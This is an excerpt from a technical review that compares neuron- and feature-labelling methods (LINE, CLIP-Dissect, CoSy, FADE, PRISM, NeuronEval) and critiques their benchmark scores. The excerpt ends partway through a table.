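### Why CLIP-Dissect has two scores on the same network

CLIP-Dissect's average AUC on the second-to-last layer of ResNet50 with ImageNet was 0.95 in the 2024 comparison and 0.87 in LINE's. The two teams used different randomly chosen neurons, but the gap of 0.08 is nearly four standard errors, so the choice of neurons is unlikely to explain it.

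The most likely cause is the word list. Kopf and colleagues added the names of the dataset's classes to CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 common words. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that the added names raised the scores, and removed the names so that each labeller would use its original vocabulary. Class names are often excellent descriptions of neurons in a layer that feeds directly into the neurons for those classes.

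INVERT's score fell by as much or more on several networks. It dropped from 0.96 to 0.88 on ResNet50 with ImageNet, and from 0.94 to 0.84 on ResNet50 with Places365. The LINE paper describes INVERT's vocabulary as ImageNet's class names, but the examples in its appendix include "bird of prey" and "white goods", broader categories that are not among the 1,000 classes. SDXL's pictures of "white goods" might show a fridge when the neuron responds to washing machines.

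The change of vocabulary also affected the ranking. On the two Places365 networks, INVERT was level with CLIP-Dissect or slightly ahead in 2024, but clearly behind on both in LINE's comparison. A CoSy score therefore depends on the word list as well as the labeller, and scores from different papers are comparable only if the word lists, layers and networks match.

A good part of LINE's lead on ResNet50 could come from its vocabulary. LINE starts from ImageNet's class names, which CLIP-Dissect did not have in that comparison. When CLIP-Dissect did have them, in 2024, it scored 0.95, close to LINE's 0.97. The neurons were different, so this is only weak evidence.

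However, LINE can evidently find good candidates without a full list of class names. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it a random tenth of the names and tested it on 50 neurons per network, its AUC on ResNet50 with ImageNet was still 0.95, and the largest drop on any network was 0.06. Llama generated more of the labels, up to 58%, which made up for the missing names. Running CLIP-Dissect with and without the class names on LINE's 100 neurons would show how much of the gap is due to the list.

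### Searching for what the benchmark rewards

LINE compares about 20 candidates for each neuron and keeps the one whose generated pictures activate it most. CoSy then generates new pictures of that candidate and checks whether they activate the neuron. A candidate that won by chance on five pictures will lose its advantage on the new ones, but a candidate that won because of a bias in SDXL will keep it. For example, if SDXL puts every cow in a field, "cow" will score well for a neuron that responds to grass in both LINE's search and CoSy's test.

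When LINE's search used FLUX instead of SDXL, CoSy's generator, its AUC on ResNet50 with ImageNet was still 0.95, against 0.88 for the best competitor. Sharing a generator with CoSy therefore accounts for little of LINE's lead. However, FLUX may share many of SDXL's tendencies, including placing cows in fields.

The test on real photographs is a better check. SigLIP estimates how well each photograph matches a description, and Zaigrajew and colleagues calculated the correlation between those estimates and the neuron's activations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. The paper prints these correlations in units of one tenth, so 0.81 in the paper means 0.081. The table here gives the actual values. Its last column is for a version of LINE that stops before Llama's first proposal and keeps the best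 concept on the starting scoreboard.

| Network | Training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect | LINE without Llama's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.035 |
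| ResNet18 | Places365 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 | 0.026 |

The highest of these correlations is 0.081, and squaring it shows that the description accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the neuron's activation. A correct description can still have a low correlation. Hardly any photograph in a large collection shows weightlifting, for example, so even a correct label cannot predict how the neuron's activation varies over all the others. But even the labels with AUCs of 0.97 are of very little use for predicting what the neuron does on a typical image.

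LINE still scores higher than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT in this test. Over all six networks, LINE averages 0.047 and the other two each average 0.024, a gap of almost nine standard errors. The advantage of LINE's descriptions therefore doesn't depend on a generator.

Describe-and-Dissect comes first on the two Places365 networks. Its lead over LINE is nearly three standard errors on ResNet50 but could be chance on ResNet18. LINE is ahead in the overall average only because that average includes the two networks affected by the bug. On the other four, Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.058 and LINE 0.056, although LINE's AUCs on those networks are higher by 0.08 to 0.20. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the low AUCs to vague descriptions, such as "various perched creatures", which a labeller tends to produce when given cropped images. Vague descriptions may lower scores less in a test that covers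 every photograph.

The last column gives the most direct evidence about the search. Llama's proposals raised LINE's average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, but its average correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047, a difference well within chance. On the ImageNet networks and DINOv3, LINE did about as well or slightly better without the proposals. They may have helped a little on the Places365 networks, which would make sense because ImageNet's class names suit scene classifiers less well. So the rounds of searching mostly improved the score LINE was searching for. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that a future version could search for high correlation instead.

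They also tried joining the three best concepts on LINE's scoreboard with "and". The correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, but the average AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96 because it was already close to its maximum of 1. An example in the appendix suggests why several concepts can help. LINE labelled one ResNet50 neuron "acorn squash" and INVERT labelled it "schnauzer", which was also second on LINE's scoreboard. The neuron probably responds to both, so each label is only half of a correct description, even though both had AUCs of at least 0.96.

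### Removing the concept from real photographs

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some of LINE's labels by editing photographs. They took images that strongly activate a neuron in ResNet50 with Places365 and had the image-editing model Qwen-Image-Edit remove the object named in the label. If the label is right, the activation should fall. Removing a volcano from photographs for the "volcano" neuron lowered its activation almost to zero, and the same happened with a steam train. Removing a barometer also lowered the activation of the neuron with that label.

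This evidence is useful because the images start as real photographs and the rest of the scene stays roughly the same. However, the paper gives examples but no overall success rate, and the editing was unreliable. Sometimes the object remained, and sometimes the model changed other things. In one of six photographs for another neuron, the activation went up. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the original, which Zaigrajew and colleagues think may lower activations by itself. Removing an unrelated object from the same photographs would show how much of the drop comes from the editing.

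A drop in activation also can't show that a label is complete. If the grass neuron were labelled "cow", removing the cow from a pasture would lower the neuron's activation and seem to confirm the label. One would have to remove the grass as well to discover that the neuron also responds to grass.

### Other labellers tested on generated images in 2026

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* introduces a labeller, CSP, that uses counterexamples as FALCON does. For each of the 30 images that activate a neuron most, CSP finds the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. It then removes what the two images' CLIP representations have in common and picks the label that best fits the remainder. For example, almost all the top images for one neuron showed a spider on a web. Other labellers produced "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures of those barely activated the neuron. The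 counterexamples contained insects and spiders without webs, and CSP produced "spider web", pictures of which activated the neuron strongly. CSP can also remove too much. For an elephant neuron, the counterexamples were other animals from the same habitat, and CSP's label was "elephant tree", a plant.

The paper compares four labellers on four networks, two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders, using 200 units from each. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses another network's activations as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. All four labellers chose from the same list of class names. The results below are averages over the four networks. Mean activation is the unit's average activation on generated pictures, as a share of its maximum on real photographs.

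| Labeller | Mean activation | AUC | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 41% | 0.87 | 0.242 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| SemanticLens | 36% | 0.81 | 0.233 |

CSP has the highest mean activation, ties for the highest AUC and comes second on correlation, behind Linear Explanations, a later labeller by Oikarinen and Weng. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* notes that Linear Explanations learns to predict activations over their whole range, which is close to what the correlation measures. INVERT and LINE also do best on the scores closest to their own objectives, AUC and mean activation respectively.

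The gaps in AUC are hard to judge because the printed standard errors, between 0.06 and 0.08, are too large to be right. AUC lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5, and with 200 units the standard error can't be above about 0.035. The printed values may reflect differences between the four networks. For mean activation, a unit-by-unit comparison shows that CSP's lead over each of the other three labellers is very unlikely to be due to chance.

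CLIP-Dissect's correlation of 0.237 in the CSP experiment is ten times its average in LINE's comparison, although both teams used SigLIP. The correlations aren't comparable because the CSP experiment covered the units with the highest average activations, while LINE's covered random neurons. The AUCs aren't comparable either, because the CSP experiment's control images were 500 photographs from a different dataset.

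*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than LINE in optimising for the test. Its labeller, SIEVE, first discards neurons that don't clearly respond more to some images than to others. For each remaining neuron, it clusters the images that activate the neuron most and uses CLIP to find two candidate labels per cluster. An image generator then makes pictures of each candidate. The score, called the activation rate, is the share of those pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. SIEVE discards the candidates that score below average and recalculates the average from the rest.

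On ResNet50 with ImageNet, SIEVE's final activation rate was 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 51% for Describe-and-Dissect. But SIEVE's figure leaves out descriptions that failed its final check, and dropping the worst descriptions raises any labeller's average. If half of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions scored 30% and the other half 86%, for example, discarding the lower half would raise its average from 58% to 86%. Without the final check, SIEVE scored 73%, still 15 points above CLIP-Dissect, though it had already discarded the neurons that are hardest to describe. Discarding doubtful labels makes sense in practice, because a missing label does less harm than a wrong one. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every labeller and report how many neurons each had left.

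The results for MILAN in this comparison conflict with CoSy's. Ji and colleagues report that 46% of the pictures generated from MILAN's descriptions activated the neuron more than 99% of photographs did. Those pictures alone would bring the AUC to 0.46, even if every other picture activated the neuron less than any photograph. CoSy gave MILAN an AUC of 0.44 on the same layer of the same network. Different neurons, prompts and versions of MILAN may explain part of the conflict, but their effect would have to be enormous to explain all of it. At least one of the two results probably doesn't reflect how MILAN usually performs.

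Ji and colleagues also tested a network trained on satellite images. SIEVE's activation rate fell to 75% and CLIP-Dissect's to 43%, partly because the generated images don't look much like overhead views.

One alternative is to find photographs of the described concept on the web. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) did this with Google Images for 64 neurons in a scene classifier. It counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the photographs of the concept activated the neuron, and 32 labels passed. That threshold is weak without a comparison, because other photographs may also activate the neuron. For example, 95% of the matching photographs activated the neuron labelled "snowy mountain", but so did 53% of the others. Of the 32 confirmed labels, 29 also passed a statistical test of whether matching photographs produced higher activations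 than the rest.

### MAIA's test with varied prompts

None of these comparisons includes MAIA, which is expensive to run on many neurons. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran it with GPT-4o, describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for ResNet50 and $116 for ViT-B/16. Rott Shaham and colleagues did score MAIA on generated images in their own test, which predates CoSy.

Each neuron had descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and human experts. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral images. For "intricate masks", for example, it might write "a Venetian mask" and "a tribal mask", with "a red bus" as a neutral prompt. A fresh copy of GPT-4 then chose, from all 42 prompts for the neuron, the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. If a description is good, the neuron should activate strongly on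 images from the best-fitting prompts and weakly on images from the worst-fitting ones.

The test covered 100 neurons in each of three networks, and the experts described a quarter of them. Each cell gives the average activation on matching images, followed by the average on neutral ones:

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
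| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 2.75 / −0.55 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

Some of the paper's averages for DINO don't match the results for individual layers, so the DINO row here uses averages recalculated from the layers. The paper gives 0.54 for MAIA's neutral images, and 1.97 and −0.23 for the experts.

MAIA's descriptions separated the two groups of images better than MILAN's in all three networks. The experts did better than MAIA on ResNet-152 and DINO, and slightly worse on CLIP. Margins of error can't be calculated because there are no standard deviations, and the experts' averages rest on about 25 neurons per network. A few neurons with very high activations could also dominate an average, because the test doesn't adjust for differences in scale as MAD does. MAIA's lead over MILAN is fairly convincing because other tests of the two found the same result.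 The gaps between MAIA and the experts are less certain.

This design deals with two problems in CoSy. Seven different prompts produce more varied pictures than 50 repetitions of one prompt, so a description has to hold for several kinds of mask. GPT-4 can also turn a phrase that is hard to draw into something concrete, such as a snowfield for "white areas". MILAN still came last, which suggests that its low CoSy scores are not only due to wording that SDXL draws poorly. Its descriptions did contain some information, though, since its matching images activated the neurons more than the neutral images did.

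The neutral images, such as a red bus, are easy to rule out because they have nothing to do with masks. The test also depends on at least one of the three descriptions being close to the truth. Otherwise, none of the 42 prompts is likely to show what the neuron responds to, and the scores will be of little use for judging which description is better.

Most of MAIA's advantage came from late layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, its matching images averaged 7.10 and its neutral ones 1.74, compared with 5.41 and 2.04 for MILAN. In the first block, the two groups differed by only 0.09 for both labellers. The experts did even worse there, as their matching images activated the neurons less than the neutral ones did, by 0.46 to 0.64. The same happened in the first block of CLIP. Either people also struggle to describe these neurons, or the generated images fail to show the colours and textures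 they had in mind.

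## Testing descriptions of language-model units on generated text

The same kind of test works for units in language models. A second language model replaces the image generator and writes passages that fit the description. These passages can express abstract ideas that an image generator can't draw.

A unit in a language model has a separate activation on each token. This activation can depend on the surrounding words, so a word that activates the unit in one sentence may not activate it in another. A test also has to reduce the activations across a passage to one number, usually the average or the maximum. If a unit's activation is 10 on one token of a 500-token passage and 0 on the rest, the maximum is 10 but the average is only 0.02.

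### Comparing related and unrelated text

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, scored descriptions this way a year before CoSy. Their labeller, SASC, works on any "module" that turns a text into a single number. It runs three-word phrases from a body of text through the module and shows GPT-3 a random 30 of the 50 phrases with the highest activations. GPT-3 proposes five descriptions of what the phrases have in common. For each description, it then writes ten short texts that fit and ten that don't. The score is

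score = (mean activation on related texts − mean activation on unrelated texts) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the module's activations on the original body of text. SASC keeps the description with the highest score. The formula is close to CoSy's MAD, except that the comparison texts are also generated.

Singh and colleagues warn that badly written unrelated texts could bias the score, and suggest using ordinary text instead. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does so because a model told to avoid a concept may mention it anyway. But when the control is ordinary text, the unit may respond to the style of the machine-written text instead of its subject, as with CoSy's control photographs.

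### Recovering 54 known topics

To test whether SASC finds correct descriptions, Singh and colleagues built 54 modules with known topics, such as sports or sarcasm. Each module uses Instructor, a model that represents texts as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. A module activates more strongly the closer a text is to the topic's name in this space. Its activation measures similarity of meaning, whereas that of FIND's concept neurons measures confidence in a yes-or-no answer.

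The table shows how often the final description matched the known topic, with and without the test on generated text:

| Setting | With the test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from a dataset on the module's topic | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy activations | 68% | 46% |

The test helped in every setting, by much more than the standard errors of 2 to 4 points. It helped most with noisy activations, but the noise affected only the choice of phrases. The scores came from clean activations, so the test would look less effective with a module that was always noisy.

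Descriptions with higher scores were also more often correct, which is direct evidence that a score on generated text tracks accuracy. Hidden units can't provide this evidence. However, the marking was lenient, because the word lists that guided the human check accepted any mention of grammar for both the "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" modules.

### Repeating the description's own words

Singh and colleagues also compared SASC's descriptions with human ones for units in BERT, an older language model from Google. SASC's descriptions scored higher 61% of the time, averaging 1.6 standard deviations against 1.0 for the human ones. The comparison is biased towards SASC because it had used the same score to pick the best of five candidate descriptions.

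In that comparison, two descriptions of one unit scored very differently although they mean nearly the same thing. A person described the unit as the verb "left", in the sense of leaving or exiting, which scored 4.44. SASC described it as "leaving or being left", which scored 0.90. The unit probably responds to the word "left" itself. The human description would lead GPT-3 to use that exact word, while SASC's could produce texts about departures or abandonment that don't contain it.

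In this case the higher score seems deserved, because the human description identified the right word. But the same tendency can hide a mistake. If a unit responds only to the word "climate", and every generated passage about climate change contains that word, the description "climate change" will score well. Testing the unit on passages about melting glaciers and carbon taxes that never use the word would reveal the error.

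Current prompts only partly deal with this. Puri and colleagues tell the writing model that it needn't state the concept explicitly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a prompt for sentences of 15 to 30 words with varied subjects and phrasings. Under both prompts, the model can still reuse the description's own words.

### Two kinds of error

Bills and colleagues, who wrote the 19 neuron puzzles, also had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) took 300 of the best descriptions, for which the predicted and real activations had a correlation of at least 0.8, and tested them in two directions.

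First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted a description and put each into a sentence. The neuron activated on 64% of them (the precision). Then the researchers searched ordinary text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that only 50% of these fitted the description (the recall). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons.

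The descriptions were therefore informative but often wrong, even though they ranked in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own score. The 50% figure may be somewhat harsh because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4's descriptions were mainly meant to cover the strongest activations.

A description can get a high score from GPT-4 and still be wrong. Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the test will almost never reveal the error. A model asked to write sentences that fit the description will use "2001" in about half of them. Generated text is therefore useful for testing cases that a description covers but that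 are rare in ordinary text.

Testing on generated text can still miss the role of context. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". The description would have passed a test on sentences that all contained phrases like "on Wednesday" and failed a test on sentences that all began with the day.

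#### Causal effect

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If the neurons described as responding to locations encode the country's identity, replacing their activations with those from the same sentence about France should change the answer to "Paris".

On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as the same number of random neurons. The exception was neurons for numbers, which changed it more often. Neurons chosen because their activations matched the concept had much larger effects, although the researchers measured that match partly on the test sentences. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task they tried.

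This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the descriptions to edit a model. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are inaccurate, because a description of what activates a neuron doesn't cover the neuron's effects. When hundreds of neurons perform the same function, replacing a few may have no effect even if their descriptions are perfect.

### FADE's four measures

Puri and colleagues built FADE to separate these questions. A language model, usually GPT-4o mini, does the writing and rating.

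| Measure | What FADE does | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | generates texts from the description | they activate the unit differently from ordinary text |
| Responsiveness | rates ordinary texts for the concept | texts with the concept activate the unit more |
| Purity | uses the same ratings | strong activations occur mainly on texts with the concept |
| Faithfulness | changes the unit's activation while the model writes | the concept appears more often in the output |

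Clarity is the measure based on generated text, and it is a rescaled AUC:

Clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|.

Clarity is 1 when the AUC is 1, and 0 when the AUC is 0.5. Because Clarity uses an absolute value, it is also 1 when the AUC is 0. The absolute value is meant to accommodate neurons that signal a concept with negative activations, but it also raises the scores of wrong descriptions. For example, two wrong descriptions with AUCs of 0.3 and 0.7 have a mean AUC of 0.5, which is the chance level, but each has a Clarity of 0.4. The chance level for Clarity is therefore above 0, and one could measure it by scoring random descriptions.

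#### What changed the scores

The next table gives average Clarity for features of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. Features are the units of a sparse autoencoder. Each average covers about 1,000 features in one layer.

| What changed | From | To | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the descriptions | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | GPT-4o | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Worked examples in the labeller's prompt | none | 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 |
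| Exemplars per feature | 5 | 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| How the prompt shows activations | brackets around tokens | numbers | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| Size of the sparse autoencoder | 16,000 features | 65,000 features | 0.57 → 0.46 |

The choice of model mattered most, but the smallest Llama often failed to follow the required output format. Scores for the 3-billion-parameter version and larger models ranged only from 0.50 to 0.61. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between brackets and numbers is too small to be reliable.

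The FADE paper also compared its own labeller, MaxAct*, with the descriptions on Neuronpedia. MaxAct* had a Clarity of 0.57 and Neuronpedia 0.43. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because MaxAct*'s prompts had been improved using FADE's results on the same layer. A simple list of the words unusually frequent in each feature's exemplars scored 0.42, about the same as Neuronpedia's written descriptions. A writing model can turn such a list into suitable text just by repeating the words.

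#### Features that need a particular context

Individual neurons in Gemma 2 had a higher average Clarity (0.67) than sparse-autoencoder features (0.57), even though the features did better on Responsiveness and Purity. Puri and colleagues think the features are so specific that a slightly imprecise description produces text that doesn't activate them. For example, MaxAct* described one feature as responding to the word "self" in computer code, but the feature activated on only some uses of the word, and the description didn't specify which. The description had low Clarity but scored 0.93 on Responsiveness and 0.81 on Purity, because those measures use real text, which often includes the missing context.

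The absolute value in Clarity could explain part of the gap between neurons and features. Neurons tend to respond at least a little to most text, so even a wrong description may move their activations up or down. Most features are inactive on most text.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) give more evidence in *Circuit Insights* that context is the difficult part. They applied FADE to transcoder features, which resemble sparse-autoencoder features but approximate what a layer computes. They found specific tokens that activated the feature without context for 33% of the features in Gemma 2, 25% in a small Llama model and 59% in GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia's descriptions were worse for the features without such tokens.

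One feature in Gemma 2 responds when a text refers back to something already mentioned, with words such as "the" or "former". Its activations highlight only the later mention. Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced which earlier tokens contributed to the activation, and showed the labeller only those tokens and the one that activated the feature. Their method produced far fewer descriptions with extremely low Clarity than methods that use only activations.

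### Several descriptions for one unit

A single description can't be complete if a unit responds to unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each unit five descriptions. PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each group. For one GPT-2 XL neuron previously thought to have a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and the articles "a" and "an".

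They score every description with a text version of CoSy. Gemini writes ten passages from the description, and the unit's average activation on each is compared with its averages on 1,000 control texts, using AUC and MAD. The results for AUC, with 59 or 60 units per row, were:

| Units | PRISM: best of five | PRISM: average of five | Other labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 (GPT-4, by Bills and colleagues) |
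| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 (Output-Centric) |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 (Output-Centric) |
| Gemma 2 features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 (Output-Centric) |

The best-of-five column scores PRISM on the best of five descriptions and the other labellers on just one. On GPT-2 XL, the best of five random descriptions, taken from other neurons, scored 0.65, as high as GPT-4's single description. PRISM's lead of 0.20 over these random descriptions is a fairer measure of its success than its lead over GPT-4. Its typical description was no better than GPT-4's, even though PRISM chooses passages by average activation, which the test also measures.

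Neither way of combining the five scores measures whether the set of descriptions is complete. Five versions of the same correct description would score well both ways. Also, four wrong descriptions don't lower the best score.

#### What random descriptions reveal

The random descriptions provide the check on hidden units that the original CoSy experiments lacked. Their average AUC was 0.52, reassuringly close to chance. However, the confidence interval for the best of five, 0.56 to 0.74, implies a standard deviation of about 0.36 between neurons, which is very large for a score between 0 and 1.

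With so much variation, the best of five independent scores should be much higher than 0.65. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of five would average 0.83. The five scores for each neuron must therefore have been similar, so the AUC of a random description depended more on the neuron than on the description. Some neurons probably respond more than others to features that all the generated passages share, such as their length or style. An AUC of 0.9 for one neuron could then be weak evidence that its description is right. Subtracting the neuron's average AUC for random descriptions would help correct for this.

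*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* concludes from the low scores in the last two rows that descriptions of neurons are more reliable than descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. The test itself may also lower these scores. Averaging over as many as 512 tokens dilutes the activation of a feature that activates on only one or two of them. The published formula for AUC also counts a tie as a failure, so a feature that is inactive on both sets of texts would score 0 instead of 0.5. That might explain why PRISM's average score for Gemma 2 features was below chance.

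### When the feature itself is unreliable

A description can also score low because the feature activates on some texts about a topic but not on others that look just like them, and no labeller could fix this. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They gave 15 of a feature's exemplars to GPT-4.1 mini, asked for ten similar texts, and measured how many activated the feature.

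In sparse autoencoders with 65,000 features, features activated on an average of 92–94% of the new texts. With a million features, the share fell to 85–87%. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, so even perfect descriptions of them would do badly on generated text.

The texts that failed seem to have been fair tests. People who saw 62 of them next to the exemplars rated 79% as indistinguishable, compared with 83% for real activating texts. The writing model wasn't simply copying the exemplars either, since a new text and an exemplar shared a run of five or more tokens 3.1% of the time, slightly less often than two exemplars did (3.7%).

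For the features in this experiment, poor descriptions seem to be the more common problem. When Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the prompt in early trials, the generated texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. But they had excluded rare features and those that stopped activating when their exemplars were cut to about 20 tokens. Of a million features, these exclusions removed 79%, including many that may depend on longer context.

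## Descriptions that are too general or too specific, and which scores notice

A description can be too general, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, or too specific, such as "black cat" for one that responds to all cats. These errors are harder to detect than the random names that Kopf and colleagues used to check CoSy. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested whether 18 scores, including CoSy's AUC and MAD, fall when a description has either error. Only five clearly passed.

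### Two lists

Their framework, NeuronEval, treats an evaluation as a comparison of two lists. For a set of images, the first list gives the neuron's activation on each image. The second records whether each image shows the described concept, as a 1 or 0 or as a probability. A score is a formula for how well the lists match. Nineteen existing methods fit this scheme, and they differ in the formula, the images, the source of the second list, and whether each entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a word. In CoSy, the second list comes from the prompts, with 1 for every image generated from the description and 0 for every control image.

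Some formulas need a cutoff, such as the top 5% of activations. If images above the cutoff count as active, then

recall = active images with the concept / all active images,

precision = active images with the concept / all images with the concept,

intersection over union (IoU) = active images with the concept / images that are active, have the concept, or both.

Recall measures how much of the neuron's activity the description covers, and precision measures how reliably the concept activates the neuron. Papers that treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two names. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

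Correlation needs no cutoff for the activations:

correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n × s₁ × s₂),

where aᵢ and cᵢ are the two lists' entries for image i, ā and c̄ are their averages, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and n is the number of images.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the difference with a neuron that activates only on pets. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates on the first three. The table gives their scores and adds correlations calculated from the same lists.

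| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet". This matters because people who rate a description against a neuron's most activating images are measuring recall. FIND's unit tests are similarly lenient towards general descriptions. Precision has the opposite weakness and is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet" alike. The activation rate that Ji and colleagues report for SIEVE is a form of precision. Only IoU and correlation put "pet" alone at the top. (The correlation for "animal" is undefined because every image contains an animal, so the second list never varies.)

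### Deleting and adding labels

To test the scores on real neurons, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng took each neuron's correct concept and altered the second list. In the missing-labels test, each 1 had a 50% chance of becoming a 0, which imitates a description that is too specific. In the extra-labels test, random 0s became 1s until there were about twice as many 1s, which imitates a description that is too general. Either change should lower the score. They rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and counted a drop only if it was more than 0.001.

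They ran both tests on eight sets of neurons from image classifiers, bird-recognition models and two versions of GPT-2. The table gives the average share of neurons whose score fell. The paper calls CoSy's AUC "Inverse AUC".

| Score | Fell after deletions | Fell after additions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| CoSy's AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
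| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half the images from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |

The five scores that passed are correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests and in matching simulations. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

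Both of CoSy's scores reliably fell when the labels became too general, but often didn't fall when the labels became too specific. The MAD in this experiment omits CoSy's division by the standard deviation of the control activations. That shouldn't affect the choice between descriptions of one neuron, because CoSy divides by the same number for every description.

The averages combine very different results. On the two sets of bird-recognition neurons, CoSy's AUC fell after deletions for every neuron, and MAD fell for about 96%. On the other six sets, AUC fell for 21–50% of neurons and MAD for 45–50%.

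Chance alone would produce a figure near 50% for MAD, because deleting half the labels at random leaves a random half of the concept's images, and their average activation is about as likely to rise as to fall. On output neurons from an ImageNet classifier, CoSy's AUC fell by more than 0.001 for only 21% of neurons, but by more than 0.0001 for 78%. It therefore usually moves in the right direction, but by far less than the roughly 0.04 that a mediocre description's AUC can change with a new set of 50 pictures.

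A real description that is too specific leaves out whole groups of images rather than random ones, as "dog" leaves out all the cats. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They replaced each broad category with its largest subcategory, and each single class with the smallest category above it. CoSy's AUC fell for 54% of neurons when the category was too narrow, compared with 52% for random deletions on the same neurons. Correlation fell for all of these neurons in both cases.

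### Why rare concepts cause the failures

The bird concepts differ from the others mainly in that they are more common. Each appears in at least 5% of the images, whereas a single ImageNet class appears in 0.1%.

An idealised neuron shows why this matters. Suppose its activation is 1 on every image with the concept and 0 on the rest, and the concept appears in a fraction γ of the images. After half the labels are gone, every image that still has a label is active. So are the images that lost their labels, but they now count as lacking the concept. They make up (γ/2) / (1 − γ/2) of that group. A labelled image ties with each of them, and a tie costs half a point, so the AUC falls by

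γ / (2(2 − γ)).

When γ is small, this is about γ/4. IoU falls by 0.5 at any frequency, because half of the active images no longer have the label. These are the scores after deletion, starting from a perfect 1:

| Share of images with the concept | CoSy's AUC | IoU | Correlation |
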